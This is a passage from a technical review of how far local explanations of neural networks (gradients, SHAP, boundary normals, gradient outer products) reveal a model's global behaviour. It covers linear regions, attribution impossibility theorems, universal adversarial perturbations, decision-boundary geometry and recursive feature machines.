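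A weaker assumption is that the output changes by at most L per unit of distance, which makes the model "L-Lipschitz". A large effect then can't be confined to a tiny region, although the gradient at one input still need not hold at neighbouring inputs. If the output rises by ε above its usual level and falls back, it must stay above that level over a stretch of at least 2ε/L, and random queries will eventually land there. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) uses this to test whether a model is sensitive to a group of features. In its example, ten pixels might contain a watermark, and L = 1. If a 5% change in these pixels can move the output by more than 1%, roughly 20,000 queries give a 90% chance of detecting it, with no false alarms.

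This figure is consistent with a chance of 2 · 0.01/0.05 = 0.4 per pixel, or about one in 10,000 for all ten pixels at once. By the same arithmetic, 20 pixels would take about 200 million queries. Bilodeau and colleagues note that the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, so the test is better suited to checking a few suspected features than to searching through all of them.

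*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) describes Lipschitz continuity as connecting the stability of a model's label in a small ball around an input with the stability of its attributions there. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes that a single local explanation of a deep network or a random forest gives no tangible information about the function unless one also knows that the function is simple or that the explanation is stable around the input. A large collection of explanations can provide some evidence of stability, since one can check whether neighbouring explanations agree, but only where the sample is dense enough to include nearby inputs.

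### More pieces than samples

A ReLU network's gradient is constant within each linear region. Units in later layers split the regions formed by earlier layers, along surfaces that bend at those regions' boundaries. In principle, the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) cites a construction by Telgarsky in which 3n + 4 units produce a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth, so 64 units can produce about a million. If trained networks were like this, a gradient would reveal almost nothing about the function even a short distance away.

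The sawtooth network seems to be atypical. Adding a little random noise to its weights destroys most of its teeth. Hanin and Rolnick prove that in a network with random initial weights, the average number of regions that a line segment crosses is proportional to the number of units and doesn't grow exponentially with depth. This is because a unit's input usually doesn't oscillate much along a line, so it crosses the unit's threshold only a few times, and each unit adds only a few regions. When they trained networks on the MNIST digits to between 95% and 98% accuracy, the number of regions along a line started at about one per unit and stayed close to that throughout training.

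A line has only one dimension, however. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) bounds the average number of on/off patterns across the whole input space by the number of units raised to the power of the number of input features. A survey, *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), gives a sharper bound. For N units and d features, the expected number of regions is at most on the order of (TN)ᵈ/d! when N is larger than d, where T is a constant that depends on the network's parameters, and on the order of 2ᴺ otherwise. For a network with three layers of 64 units (192 in all), the bound is about 18,000 regions with two input features and T = 1. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, it is 2¹⁹², or about 6 × 10⁵⁷. "Surprisingly few" is relative to the theoretical maximum for deep networks, and the bound still allows every image in a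 dataset to have its own region.

The regions are also small. In the MNIST experiments, the average distance from an input to the edge of its region was between 0.4/N and 1.5/N, where N is the number of units. For 192 units, that is less than 0.01, far less than the distance between images of different digits. A gradient therefore describes the network exactly only for imperceptible changes to the input.

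But the number of regions matters less than how much the gradient changes from one to the next. Suppose a network approximates x² between −1 and 1 with 1,000 linear pieces of equal width. Each piece has a different slope, but the slopes rise from about −2 to about 2 in steps of 0.004, so regressing slope on x recovers the rule "slope = 2x" almost perfectly. The pieces exist only because the network represents a smooth curve with straight segments. Training may also remove some regions. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) cites experiments in which the number of regions dropped suddenly late in training, as the network became more robust to adversarial inputs (inputs altered slightly to change the label).

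In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), Black, Sharkey and colleagues propose grouping the regions, which they call polytopes because they have flat sides. They give each region a code with one digit per unit, 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. The codes of two regions that share a side differ in one digit. Unless that unit's weights are unusually large, the linear functions in the two regions are similar, so the number of differing digits is a rough measure of how differently the network treats two inputs. One can then cluster the codes and describe the clusters instead of the regions.

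They tested the idea in two networks, the image classifier InceptionV1 and the small language model GPT2-small, using hidden-layer activations as the inputs to be divided into regions. In both networks, most clusters of activations had a single recognisable meaning, such as one kind of animal, and clustering the codes also grouped examples with similar meanings. In InceptionV1, the boundaries between regions were slightly but significantly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. This pattern was absent in an untrained network and became stronger in later layers of the trained one.

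Black and colleagues also expected that if they scaled an activation up or down, the predicted class would change where the activation crossed many boundaries. Boundaries did cluster around class changes when they scaled it down, but scaling it up often changed the class in places with few boundaries. They are unsure whether the approach's gains outweigh its drawbacks, because it replaces directions that would be valid everywhere with directions valid only locally.

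These experiments concern "global" trends in the sense of groups of inputs that the model treats alike. The results are encouraging, but Black and colleagues judged most of the clusters by looking at examples. This shows that the members of a cluster resemble one another, not that the network applies nearly the same linear function to all of them. One side result may be more useful for finding global trends. Directions they extracted from the activations with a standard factorisation method mostly kept a single meaning across many regions.

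### Gradients that do not affect the prediction

Most classifiers with several labels turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_C))

A softmax classifier computes probabilities by exponentiating each label's score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function g(x) to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because each exponential is multiplied by exp(g), which cancels. But the gradient of every score changes by ∇g, and since g is arbitrary, the gradient of a single score can be made to take any value at a given input.

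In the running example, let the positive label have the score x1 · x2/2 and the negative label −x1 · x2/2. Adding 10 · x3 to both scores does not change which is higher, but it changes the gradient of the positive score from (x2/2, x1/2, 0) to (x2/2, x1/2, 10), and its gradient outer product matrix from diag(1/4, 1/4, 0) to diag(1/4, 1/4, 100). The irrelevant feature x3 then appears to dominate the model at every input. More data would not help, because all the explanations are misleading in the same way.

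*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG19, a network for classifying photographs. After a change that left the network's probabilities the same, heatmaps computed from the scores highlighted the upper left corner of an image regardless of its content, while heatmaps computed from the probabilities did not change. Such a discrepancy might also arise by accident. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two training runs could in principle produce models with the same outputs near an input but very different score gradients.

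The remedy is to take the difference between two scores:

∇(fᵢ + g) − ∇(fⱼ + g) = ∇fᵢ − ∇fⱼ

In the example, the difference between the positive and negative scores is x1 · x2 with or without the extra term, and its gradient is (x2, x1, 0). The decision boundary is where two scores are equal, so adding g does not move it, and the boundary normals stay the same too. Gradients of the logarithm of a probability are also safe, because they are weighted averages of such differences:

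∇ log pᵢ = Σⱼ pⱼ · (∇fᵢ − ∇fⱼ)

Gradients of the probability pᵢ have a weakness of their own, which Srinivas and Fleuret mention. When the model is very confident, pᵢ is close to 1 and its gradient is close to zero, so a little noise can swamp it. The difference between the top score and the runner-up does not shrink in this way.

A subtler manipulation still works on score differences. Srinivas and Fleuret add a tiny, rapidly oscillating term to the loss, which barely changes the loss's value but can change its gradient enormously. Adding a similar term, 0.001 · sin(10,000 · x3), to the score difference x1 · x2 gives a slope of up to 10 in x3, so at many boundary points the normal points mainly along x3. Unlike the shift by g, this changes the model's decisions, but only for inputs extremely close to the boundary. Fitting a local surrogate over a neighbourhood much wider than the oscillations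 averages them out.

Score gradients can be arbitrary, yet in ordinary networks they often highlight sensible parts of an image. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this happens because the score for a label also acts as a rough estimate of how common an image is among images with that label, so its gradient follows the structure of the images. They trained versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. One version had a penalty that improved this implicit estimate, another had one that worsened it, and a third had a penalty on the length of its gradients. They then replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients and measured how much accuracy the network kept. Gradients from the first and third versions were the best at finding unimportant pixels. They even identified the pixels that did not matter to the ordinary network better than that network's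 own gradients did.

This suggests that an orderly pattern in score gradients across a dataset may reflect the images more than how the network tells the classes apart. This is another reason to use score differences when looking for trends in the network's decisions, since whatever the classes have in common cancels out.

### Impossibility theorems for attributions

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a more general negative result about attribution methods that are *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores for an input add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and its average output over a baseline, which is a reference input or a population of them. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.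 Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input to the actual one and multiplies each entry by that feature's change between the two inputs. With the origin as baseline, it gives (1, 1, 0) at the point (2, 1, 0) of the running example, the same as SHAP.

The theorem concerns someone who sees only the attribution and must guess which of two possibilities, A or B, describes how the output responds to one feature near one input. For example, A might be that the output rises with the feature and B that it falls. The guaranteed probability of recognising A plus that of recognising B is at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. "Guaranteed" means the worst case over all models that behave in the given way near the input.

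The theorem requires the baseline to give some weight to values of the feature outside the neighbourhood, as any ordinary dataset does. It also requires the class of possible models to include functions that behave as in A or B near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the second condition, but linear models do not.

A positive attribution doesn't imply that raising the feature would raise the output, as a model f with one feature shows. Suppose the input is 0.1 and the baseline is uniform between −1 and 1. Completeness alone fixes the attribution as f(0.1) minus the average of f over the baseline. For f(x) = x, this is 0.1 − 0 = 0.1. A second model equals −x near the input but differs further away, so that its average is −0.2. Its attribution is −0.1 − (−0.2) = 0.1 as well, even though it falls at the input while the first model rises, because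 an attribution also depends on what the model does far from the input.

Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in models less contrived than such pairs. In the simple family a · xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution and a suitable baseline, the attribution at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope for between a quarter and a half of the models. They also trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and tested whether attributions could show which way to move a feature to raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on images. The image tests treated single pixels as features, so the results may not apply to larger patches.

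The theorem does not apply to raw gradients because they are not complete. A gradient's entries need not sum to any particular value, and they do not depend on a baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for sufficiently small changes, a gradient reliably separates models that are sensitive to a feature from those that are not. This is not guaranteed for larger changes, because the function can bend just beyond the point where the gradient was taken.

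The theorem also covers only the attribution at a single input, so it does not rule out learning from attributions at many inputs. In the one-feature example, the attributions at 0.2 are 0.2 for the rising model and −0.2 + 0.2 = 0 for the falling one, which distinguishes the two models. In general, the difference between a complete method's total scores at two inputs equals the difference between the model's outputs at those inputs. Collections of SHAP values can therefore show how the output changes between inputs, but running the model at both inputs gives the same information. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly.

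### Disagreement at the same input

At (2, 1, 0) in the running example, the gradient was (1, 2, 0), the SHAP values were (1, 1, 0) and the nearest boundary normal was (0, 1, 0). Occlusion, which sets one feature at a time to zero, gives (2, 2, 0), whose entries add up to twice the output. All four are correct, but they describe different things. The gradient describes a tiny change, the SHAP values the difference from an average, the boundary normal the shortest way to change the label, and occlusion the removal of a feature.

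No method can be best in every neighbourhood, so Han and colleagues recommend choosing the one that reproduces the model most faithfully in the neighbourhood of interest. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail even in the neighbourhood of the input being explained.

Someone combining explanations across a dataset therefore needs to use one method and one definition of "near" throughout. If the width of the neighbourhood varied with the input, a trend in the explanations could come from the method rather than the model. Comparing linear fits over a narrow and a wide neighbourhood of the same input can still be informative, because if they disagree, the function must be curved somewhere between the two scales.

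### The cost of computing a global explanation

Sometimes the information is available in principle but would take too long to compute. Researchers study this using explanations with an exact logical meaning. One such explanation is a *sufficient reason*, a set of features whose current values guarantee the predicted label, whatever values the other features take. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) calls a set a *global* sufficient reason if it is a sufficient reason for every possible input.

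A loan model might approve an applicant only if income and credit history are both good. For an applicant who is poor on both, either one alone is a sufficient reason for the refusal. For an approved applicant, only the two together are sufficient. The pair is therefore the global sufficient reason.

Bassan and colleagues prove that this difference is general. One prediction can have on the order of 2ⁿ/√n sufficient reasons that cannot be made any smaller, where n is the number of yes/no features. For 20 features, that is roughly 200,000. But there is only one minimal global sufficient reason, which consists of every feature that can change the label on its own at some input. A single local explanation can therefore prove that a feature belongs in the set, but proving that a feature does not belong requires a statement about every input, which is the missed-region problem in logical form.

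The uniqueness has a surprising effect on the difficulty of finding the smallest sufficient reason:

| Model | For one prediction | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| ReLU network | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | coNP-complete |

Polynomial time means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for NP-complete or coNP-complete problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Σ₂ᴾ-complete problems are believed to be harder still. For decision trees and networks, the local question is harder than the global one because it involves searching through many candidate sets. The global question has only one minimal set, so testing the features one at a time is enough. For a network, each test takes about one run of a verifier, a program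 that either proves a property of the network or finds a counterexample, and each run can be very slow.

For linear classifiers, local explanations are easier to find than global ones. The weights and feature values show directly how much each feature contributes to one applicant's score. The weights explain the score for every other applicant too, but it can still be hard to tell whether a feature can ever change the label. That requires finding out whether some combination of the other features brings the score close enough to the threshold, which is a version of the subset sum problem, a well-known hard problem.

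An exact global sufficient reason is often not very useful because it must include every feature that ever matters, which in practice may be nearly all of them. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) studies a looser version. In this version, a set of features is a good global explanation if the model usually gives the same label to a randomly drawn input and a second input drawn at random from those that match it on that set.

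In the loan example, suppose that income and credit history are each good with probability 1/2, independently. Two random applicants get the same decision with probability 0.625. This rises to 0.75 if they share the same income level, and to 1 if they also share the same credit history. Adding a feature can never lower this global average, but it can lower the probability for a single applicant. For example, the model refuses an applicant with good income and poor credit history. It refuses 75% of all applicants but only 50% of those with good income, so knowing this applicant's income makes the refusal harder to predict.

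Because the global average never falls as features are added, one can start with all the features and discard them one at a time while the average stays above a chosen level. This leaves a set from which nothing more can be removed. Bassan and colleagues show that the procedure takes polynomial time for any model, including neural networks, if the population is a fixed dataset, while the corresponding problem for a single prediction is NP-hard. They can also approximate the smallest global set to within a constant factor, which they prove is impossible for local explanations under standard complexity assumptions.

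The restriction to a fixed dataset is serious. In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) object that when there are many features, a dataset covers a negligible fraction of the input space, and an explanation fitted to it can miss interactions that appear only elsewhere. They instead assume that the features are independent and that every combination of their values is possible, and they query the model at inputs they choose.

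The method writes the classifier as a weighted sum of products of functions of single features. It searches for the products with large weights and discards whole families of products whose combined weight is small. With high probability, it finds a set of at most k features that is nearly as good as the best set of that size. The running time grows only polynomially with the total number of features, but it also depends on (ck/ε)ᵏ, where c is the largest number of values a feature can take and ε is the permitted shortfall from the best set. For yes/no features and ε = 0.1, this factor is 1,600 for two features and 10 billion for five.

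In the running example, a simpler search can miss the features that matter. Let each feature be −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let the label be the sign of x1 · x2. Two random inputs have the same label half the time, and fixing x1 alone or x2 alone doesn't change that. A search that adds the most helpful feature at each step therefore scores x1 and x2 no higher than x3. In the weighted sum, the product x1 · x2 has all the weight. In Koriche and Bounia's experiments on neural networks, their method found the best set more often than a step-by-step search did, and its advantage grew with the size of the set.

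Both kinds of global explanation identify which features determine the label over a stated population, but not whether raising a feature's value makes a given label more or less likely. Koriche and Bounia's guarantee also depends on the features being independent. In real loan applications, income and debt are related, so some of the combinations their method queries may be rare among applicants.

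## Gradients and boundary normals measured in trained networks

The theorems don't establish how much the gradients of a trained network share common directions. An image classifier may take about 150,000 numbers as input, and its decision boundary could have a different orientation near every photograph. Each local explanation would then apply only near its own photograph. To find out, researchers have computed gradients or boundary normals at many data points, stacked them in a matrix and looked for recurring directions. Such directions exist, but it is less clear how often a person could describe one in words.

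### How boundary normals spread out

In an early study, *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues tested CaffeNet, an image classifier of the time, on photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 labels. For each photograph they computed the boundary normal and scaled it to length one. They made the normals the columns of a matrix N and computed its singular values. These measure how the normals spread over a set of perpendicular directions. The first direction captures as much of the normals' total squared length as any one direction can, the second captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on.

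The calculation is close to Lee and Landgrebe's decision boundary feature matrix. The matrix N · Nᵀ divided by the number of photographs is the average outer product of the normals, and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values of N divided by the same number. In the running example, x1 · x2 with 1,000 standard normal inputs, about half the normals lie along x1 and half along x2, so N has two singular values of about 22 and a third singular value of zero. A linear classifier with two labels would give only one nonzero singular value. Normals pointing in random directions would give singular values that decline slowly, because no direction would account for much more of the normals than any other.

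The singular values of a matrix of CaffeNet's boundary normals fell quickly, unlike those of a matrix of random vectors. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took this as a sign that most normals near photographs lie in a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the input space. They tested this by moving photographs that had not contributed to the matrix in a random direction within the span of its first 100 singular vectors. The step had length 2,000, about 4% of a typical photograph's length as a vector. It changed nearly 38% of the labels, compared with 10% for a step of the same length in a random direction in the whole input space.

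The restriction may make such a difference because a random step of length L in a space of k dimensions typically moves about L/√k along any one fixed direction. A step of 2,000 moves only about 5 units along a given normal in the whole input space, but about 200 in a 100-dimensional space that contains the normal. The boundary is roughly 50 units from most photographs in the paper's figures, so the restricted step moves far enough along the normal to cross it, while the unrestricted step usually does not.

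The reduction from about 150,000 dimensions to 100 is impressive, but it does not strictly identify the relevant subspace, since some normals may lie partly outside the 100 dimensions. The result is also hard to interpret, because each singular vector is a pattern of positive and negative weights over all the pixels, and the paper attaches no meaning to any of them. Singling out the most effective direction does not help either. In another network, GoogLeNet, the same researchers found several nearly perpendicular directions that each changed most labels, with the cosine of the angle between any two at most 0.1.

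The photographs' new labels are easier to interpret, although they show how the network classifies altered photographs rather than ordinary ones. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shifted all the photographs in one such direction, most received one of a few "dominant" labels. The researchers suggest that these labels occupy large regions of the input space.

A shared direction computed for VGG-19 changed more than half the labels assigned by each of five other networks. The order in the normals must therefore come partly from something the networks have in common, such as the photographs they were trained on. To find what is peculiar to one model, an auditor would have to compare its shared directions with those of other models.

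### Normals that turn in the same way

With two labels and a flat boundary, a step that moves inputs on one side across the boundary moves those on the other side further from it. If the labels are equally common, a single step can change at most half of them. Yet the most effective direction that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found for CaffeNet changed 85% of labels with a step of length 2,000. CaffeNet has many labels, so flat boundaries might still explain this. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) worked out how much of the effect flat boundaries can explain.

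Suppose that every input is one unit from the decision boundary, that the boundary is flat nearby, and that nearly all the normals lie in an m-dimensional subspace. Then there is provably a single direction in which a step of order √m, taken one way or the other, changes the labels of most inputs. For a linear classifier with L labels, the normals are differences between weight vectors, so m is at most L − 1. In deep networks, the subspace usually needs more dimensions than there are labels, and the guaranteed step is too long to explain how easily the labels change.

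The second model allows the boundary to curve. Curvature is positive when the boundary bends round the input, as a circle bends round a point inside it. For example, the boundary of the bowl minus 1/2 is the circle x1² + x2² = 1 in the plane of the first two features. From the centre, a step of slightly more than one unit in any direction in the plane changes the label. For an input outside the circle, the curvature is negative, and a step sideways may never reach the boundary. If the boundary has curvature of at least κ in most directions of some m-dimensional subspace, near almost every input, then a single step of about 1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ changes most labels. The theorem holds without any assumption about the normals.

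LeNet, a small network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, appears to satisfy this condition. As in the network that Fawzi and colleagues studied, the directions in which its boundary curved most near a sample of training images were also directions of strong curvature near other images. In LeNet this curvature was positive. The boundary was almost flat in random directions. A random direction in the subspace spanned by the high-curvature directions changed nearly 85% of labels, with a step one fifth as long as random noise would need. Directions drawn from the span of the normals changed fewer labels.

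Curvature is the rate at which the normal turns as one moves along the boundary, so the result means that the normals near many different images turn in similar ways. A list of separate normals would not reveal this regularity. But it is no easier to describe in words, because the directions are again patterns of pixels. LeNet shared several of these directions with a network of a different design.

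### Distance, curvature and neighbouring labels

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, examined 100 CIFAR-10 test images that their networks classified correctly. For each image, they searched for the nearest boundary point, then repeatedly for the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to all the previous ones, until they had 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly with each new direction. The boundary was also usually not much further away along random directions within these 50 dimensions.

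If the boundary were a single flat surface, a step perpendicular to the normal would never reach it. Since the boundary lies nearby in 50 perpendicular directions, it must bend, or pieces of boundary with several other labels must lie close by. A boundary normal still correctly describes the shortest route to another label, but many other routes are only slightly longer, and a dataset of explanations with one normal per image leaves them out.

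At every boundary point they measured, Paiton and colleagues found positive curvature in some directions and negative curvature in others. In networks trained in the ordinary way, the mean curvature near images tended to be negative. This is compatible with the shared positive directions in LeNet, because a boundary in the space of CIFAR-10 images has 3,071 principal curvatures, and their mean can be negative even if a few are strongly positive. The 2026 measurements also used a new set of directions for each image, so they do not show whether different images share directions.

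The boundary's shape and its distance from the images depended much more on how a network was trained than on its architecture or accuracy. In networks trained on adversarial inputs, the boundary was flatter and further from the images. A gradient or normal should therefore remain accurate over a larger neighbourhood in these networks, and combining many gradients or normals should be safer. Test accuracy is a poor guide to how far a local explanation holds, because two networks with the same accuracy can differ greatly in this.

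Paiton and colleagues also recorded which other labels lay near each image, which gives a global description based on labels instead of pixels. In the ordinary network, the nearby labels were least varied for cars and most varied for trucks, out of ten classes. Training on adversarial inputs made them more varied for every class except birds and ships. Paiton and colleagues interpret this as a weaker link between how close labels lie and how similar they are in meaning. A table of nearby labels might be enough to show which mistakes a network is closest to making, without looking at any gradients.

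### Whether gradients are largest at the boundary

Averaging the outer products of gradients gives more weight to inputs with long gradients. If gradients are longest near the decision boundary, the resulting matrix mostly describes borderline cases. In *Dynamics to decision*, Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026) prove that whether this happens depends on which output one differentiates, the loss used in training and the number of labels.

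Their basic case has two equally common classes, each normally distributed with the same variance σ² in every direction. The best possible classifier has a flat boundary halfway between the class means. If p is the probability that it gives to one class, the length of the gradient of p is

α · p · (1 − p)

where α is the distance between the means divided by σ². The length is greatest at the boundary, where p = 0.5. At an input where p = 0.98, the gradient is about 13 times shorter, so its outer product contributes about 160 times less to the average. The direction is the boundary normal everywhere.

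Differentiating the score from which the network computes p gives a different result. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the ideal score is α · r, where r is the signed distance from the boundary, so its gradient is the same at every input. Training the score to match targets of −1 and 1 with squared error instead makes the ideal score tanh(α · r/2), whose gradient is again longest at the boundary. Both scores lead to the same decisions.

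With three classes whose means form an equilateral triangle, sensitivity can even be lowest at the boundary. Panahi and colleagues measure sensitivity by how much a tiny change in the input can alter the three class probabilities. At a point on the boundary between two classes, both have the same probability a, which lies between 1/3 and 1/2. Sensitivity peaks as one crosses the boundary where a is above roughly 0.379, and dips where a is below that value, near the point where all three classes are equally likely. A small trained network showed both patterns, with a dip at a = 0.35 and a peak at a = 0.40. In the theorem, the most sensitive direction at the boundary is the boundary normal in both cases.

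So a gradient's direction is a more reliable guide to the boundary than its length, at least in these simple models. Scaling every vector to length one before stacking, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did with their normals, stops borderline or confident cases from dominating. The alternative is to keep the lengths and state which output they refer to.

Hidden layers complicate this further, because they may compute things that the network's output ignores. Panahi and colleagues give an example with two hidden units, tanh(x1) and tanh(2(x1 − 1)), and an output that uses only the first. From the decision boundary at x1 = 0 to the point x1 = 1, the sensitivity of the whole hidden layer rises from 1.01 to 2.04, while the part that affects the output falls from 1 to 0.42. They also retrained a small network to reduce this unused sensitivity. Afterwards, the hidden layer was more sensitive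 at 0.12% of test points than at their nearest boundary points, compared with 19.2% in a copy given ordinary further training, and accuracy hardly changed. Their experiments all used two-dimensional artificial data, so it is unknown how often large networks behave this way.

### The neural feature ansatz

The shared directions discussed so far describe what networks do after training. In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) make the stronger claim that networks learn through the gradient outer product matrix.

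A layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W. For a direction v of length one, vᵀWᵀWv is the squared length of Wv, so the matrix WᵀW shows how strongly the layer amplifies each direction. The *neural feature ansatz* (an ansatz is a working assumption) states that in a trained network

WᵀW ∝ average of ∇f · ∇fᵀ

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to that layer's input and the average is over the training examples. For the first layer, the right-hand side is the ordinary gradient outer product matrix. The layer would then amplify exactly those directions to which the output is most sensitive. Later work often uses a power of the right-hand side instead.

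Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular classification tasks. The median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85, and the outer products matched the trained weights better than the initial weights did. On four tasks with CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs, the first-layer correlations were between 0.970 and 0.998.

Part of this agreement follows from the chain rule. If the network computes g(Wx), its input gradient is Wᵀ∇g, and so

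G = Wᵀ · E[∇g · ∇gᵀ] · W

Whatever the network has learned, its output cannot respond to a direction that W maps to zero. The ansatz adds that the matrix in the middle has little effect, as it would if it were close to a multiple of the identity. One of the paper's theorems has this form and holds for any first-layer weights, assuming normally distributed inputs and later layers that are random and extremely wide. A high correlation therefore does not by itself show that a network has learned something sensible.

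More persuasive evidence is that people can sometimes interpret the matrix and test their interpretation. The diagonal of G, which gives the mean squared slope for each pixel, can be displayed as an image. For a network trained to detect glasses, the diagonal of WᵀW formed a glasses-shaped pattern. For one trained to detect lipstick, the diagonals of both G and WᵀW unexpectedly highlighted the eyes.

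Radhakrishnan and colleagues checked the lipstick network by editing test photographs. The network was 90.79% accurate on the originals. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered accuracy by 3.66 percentage points. Replacing the eyes, using a mask taken from the diagonal of G, lowered it by 27.22 points, to slightly above chance. The two edits may have covered areas of different sizes, which makes the comparison less exact. Still, averaging many local gradients led to a correct prediction about unseen photographs.

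The average is a recognisable picture partly because the faces occupy roughly the same position in every photograph, so a given pixel falls on nearly the same part of the face throughout the dataset. If the faces could appear anywhere, the same calculation would blur eyes, mouths and background together. Even with aligned faces, the map shows only where the network is sensitive. It does not show whether the network responds to make-up, the shape of the eyes or something else that is more common among people wearing lipstick, because squared slopes have no sign and the diagonal ignores how pixels combine.

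In another test, they kept only the 553 of 27,648 pixel values (2%) with the largest diagonal entries in WᵀW and trained new networks on them. Many of these networks were more accurate than the originals. The 553 values were evidently enough for these tasks, although a new network may use them differently from the original.

### Recursive feature machines

If the gradient outer product matrix contains what a network needs to learn, other kinds of model should be able to use it too. Radhakrishnan and colleagues built such a model from a kernel machine, the similarity-based model that Zhu and colleagues also used. An ordinary kernel machine fixes its measure of similarity in advance, but their *recursive feature machine* adjusts it as follows.

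1. Start with M equal to the identity matrix, which treats all features alike.
2. Fit the kernel machine, with the similarity of inputs x and z given by exp(−γ · √((x − z)ᵀM(x − z))), where γ is a constant.
3. Compute the fitted model's gradient at every training input and average the outer products.
4. Replace M with this average and return to step 2.

Suppose the data come from the running example. The first fit counts two inputs as dissimilar if they differ in x3, even though x3 has no effect. If the fitted gradients are still roughly right, M is close to diag(1, 1, 0). In the next round, differences in x3 hardly count, and each prediction can draw on training inputs that are close in x1 and x2.

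On the 121 tabular tasks, the recursive feature machine averaged 85.4% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for the same kernel without the updates and 79.4% for the neural networks tested. The gain over the plain kernel is small, but it comes entirely from averaged local information and was measured on new data. On 12 CelebA tasks, the main eigenvector of M had a correlation above 0.99 with that of a trained network's first-layer matrix WᵀW.

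*K-Inverse-RFM* (Pasternak, 2025), a master's thesis, found limits to the resemblance between recursive feature machines and neural networks on mathematical tasks such as modular arithmetic. The recursive feature machine fell behind the networks when some training labels were wrong, when some kinds of example were much more common than others, or when the numbers had a complicated encoding. Transforming the training labels closed some or all of the gap, which suggests that the gap came at least partly from how the kernel machine fits its data and not only from the outer products.

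### Order that a reader cannot see

Modular arithmetic is a good test of whether an orderly matrix is also readable, because we know the rule the model has to learn. Adding modulo 61 is like adding hours on a clock with 61 hours, numbered from 0 to 60. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) trained recursive feature machines to do this from a random subset of all the pairs of numbers. Each input is a list of 122 entries, 61 for each of the two numbers, and every entry is zero except the two that mark the chosen numbers.

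The model fitted its training examples perfectly from the first round, but it got almost all the other pairs wrong for about eight rounds before its accuracy on them climbed steeply to 100%. During the early rounds, while accuracy was not improving, the gradient outer product matrix was gradually developing stripes. In the part of the final matrix that relates the first number to the second, each row was the previous row shifted by one place, with the end wrapping round to the beginning. Each entry there depends only on the two numbers' relative positions on the clock (in some cases, on their sum). Someone who sees the stripes could reasonably guess that the model treats numbers as points on a circle.

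For multiplication modulo 61, the matrix looked disordered until Mallinar and colleagues sorted the numbers by their discrete logarithms, the powers to which 2 must be raised to get them. The same stripes then appeared. Modulo 5, for example, successive powers of 2, starting from 2⁰, are 1, 2, 4 and 3 (because 8 leaves a remainder of 3), so the numbers go in that order. Multiplying two powers of 2 means adding their exponents, so in this order multiplication works like addition.

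The matrix for multiplication is as regular as the matrix for addition, but seeing the pattern requires knowing a fact from number theory. A researcher who didn't know it might examine every gradient in the dataset and conclude that the model had no global structure. Mallinar and colleagues followed the early progress by measuring how far a matrix deviates from perfect stripes. This measure has the same problem, because researchers can compute it only after deciding to look for stripes and finding the right order.

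These matrices do not have a few large eigenvalues and many small ones, so the usual check for order, counting the important directions as one might for CaffeNet's normals, would have missed the pattern.

The stripes also do not determine how the model calculates its answer. Ordinary kernel machines learned modular arithmetic easily after Mallinar and colleagues transformed the inputs with *random* striped matrices, so the particular numbers in the learned matrix seem not to matter much. Their theoretical analysis indicates that such features lead a kernel machine to do modular arithmetic using Fourier transforms, which represent a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Earlier researchers had proposed the same method for neural networks. The neural networks that Mallinar and colleagues trained also developed striped weight matrices, closely correlated with their gradient outer products. The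 account of the method came from mathematical analysis of the task, with the stripes as a clue.

### When weights and gradients disagree

*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) constructs a case in which the neural feature ansatz fails almost completely, so high correlations on ordinary data don't show that the ansatz must hold. Mikhail Belkin is an author of both this paper and the one that proposed the ansatz.

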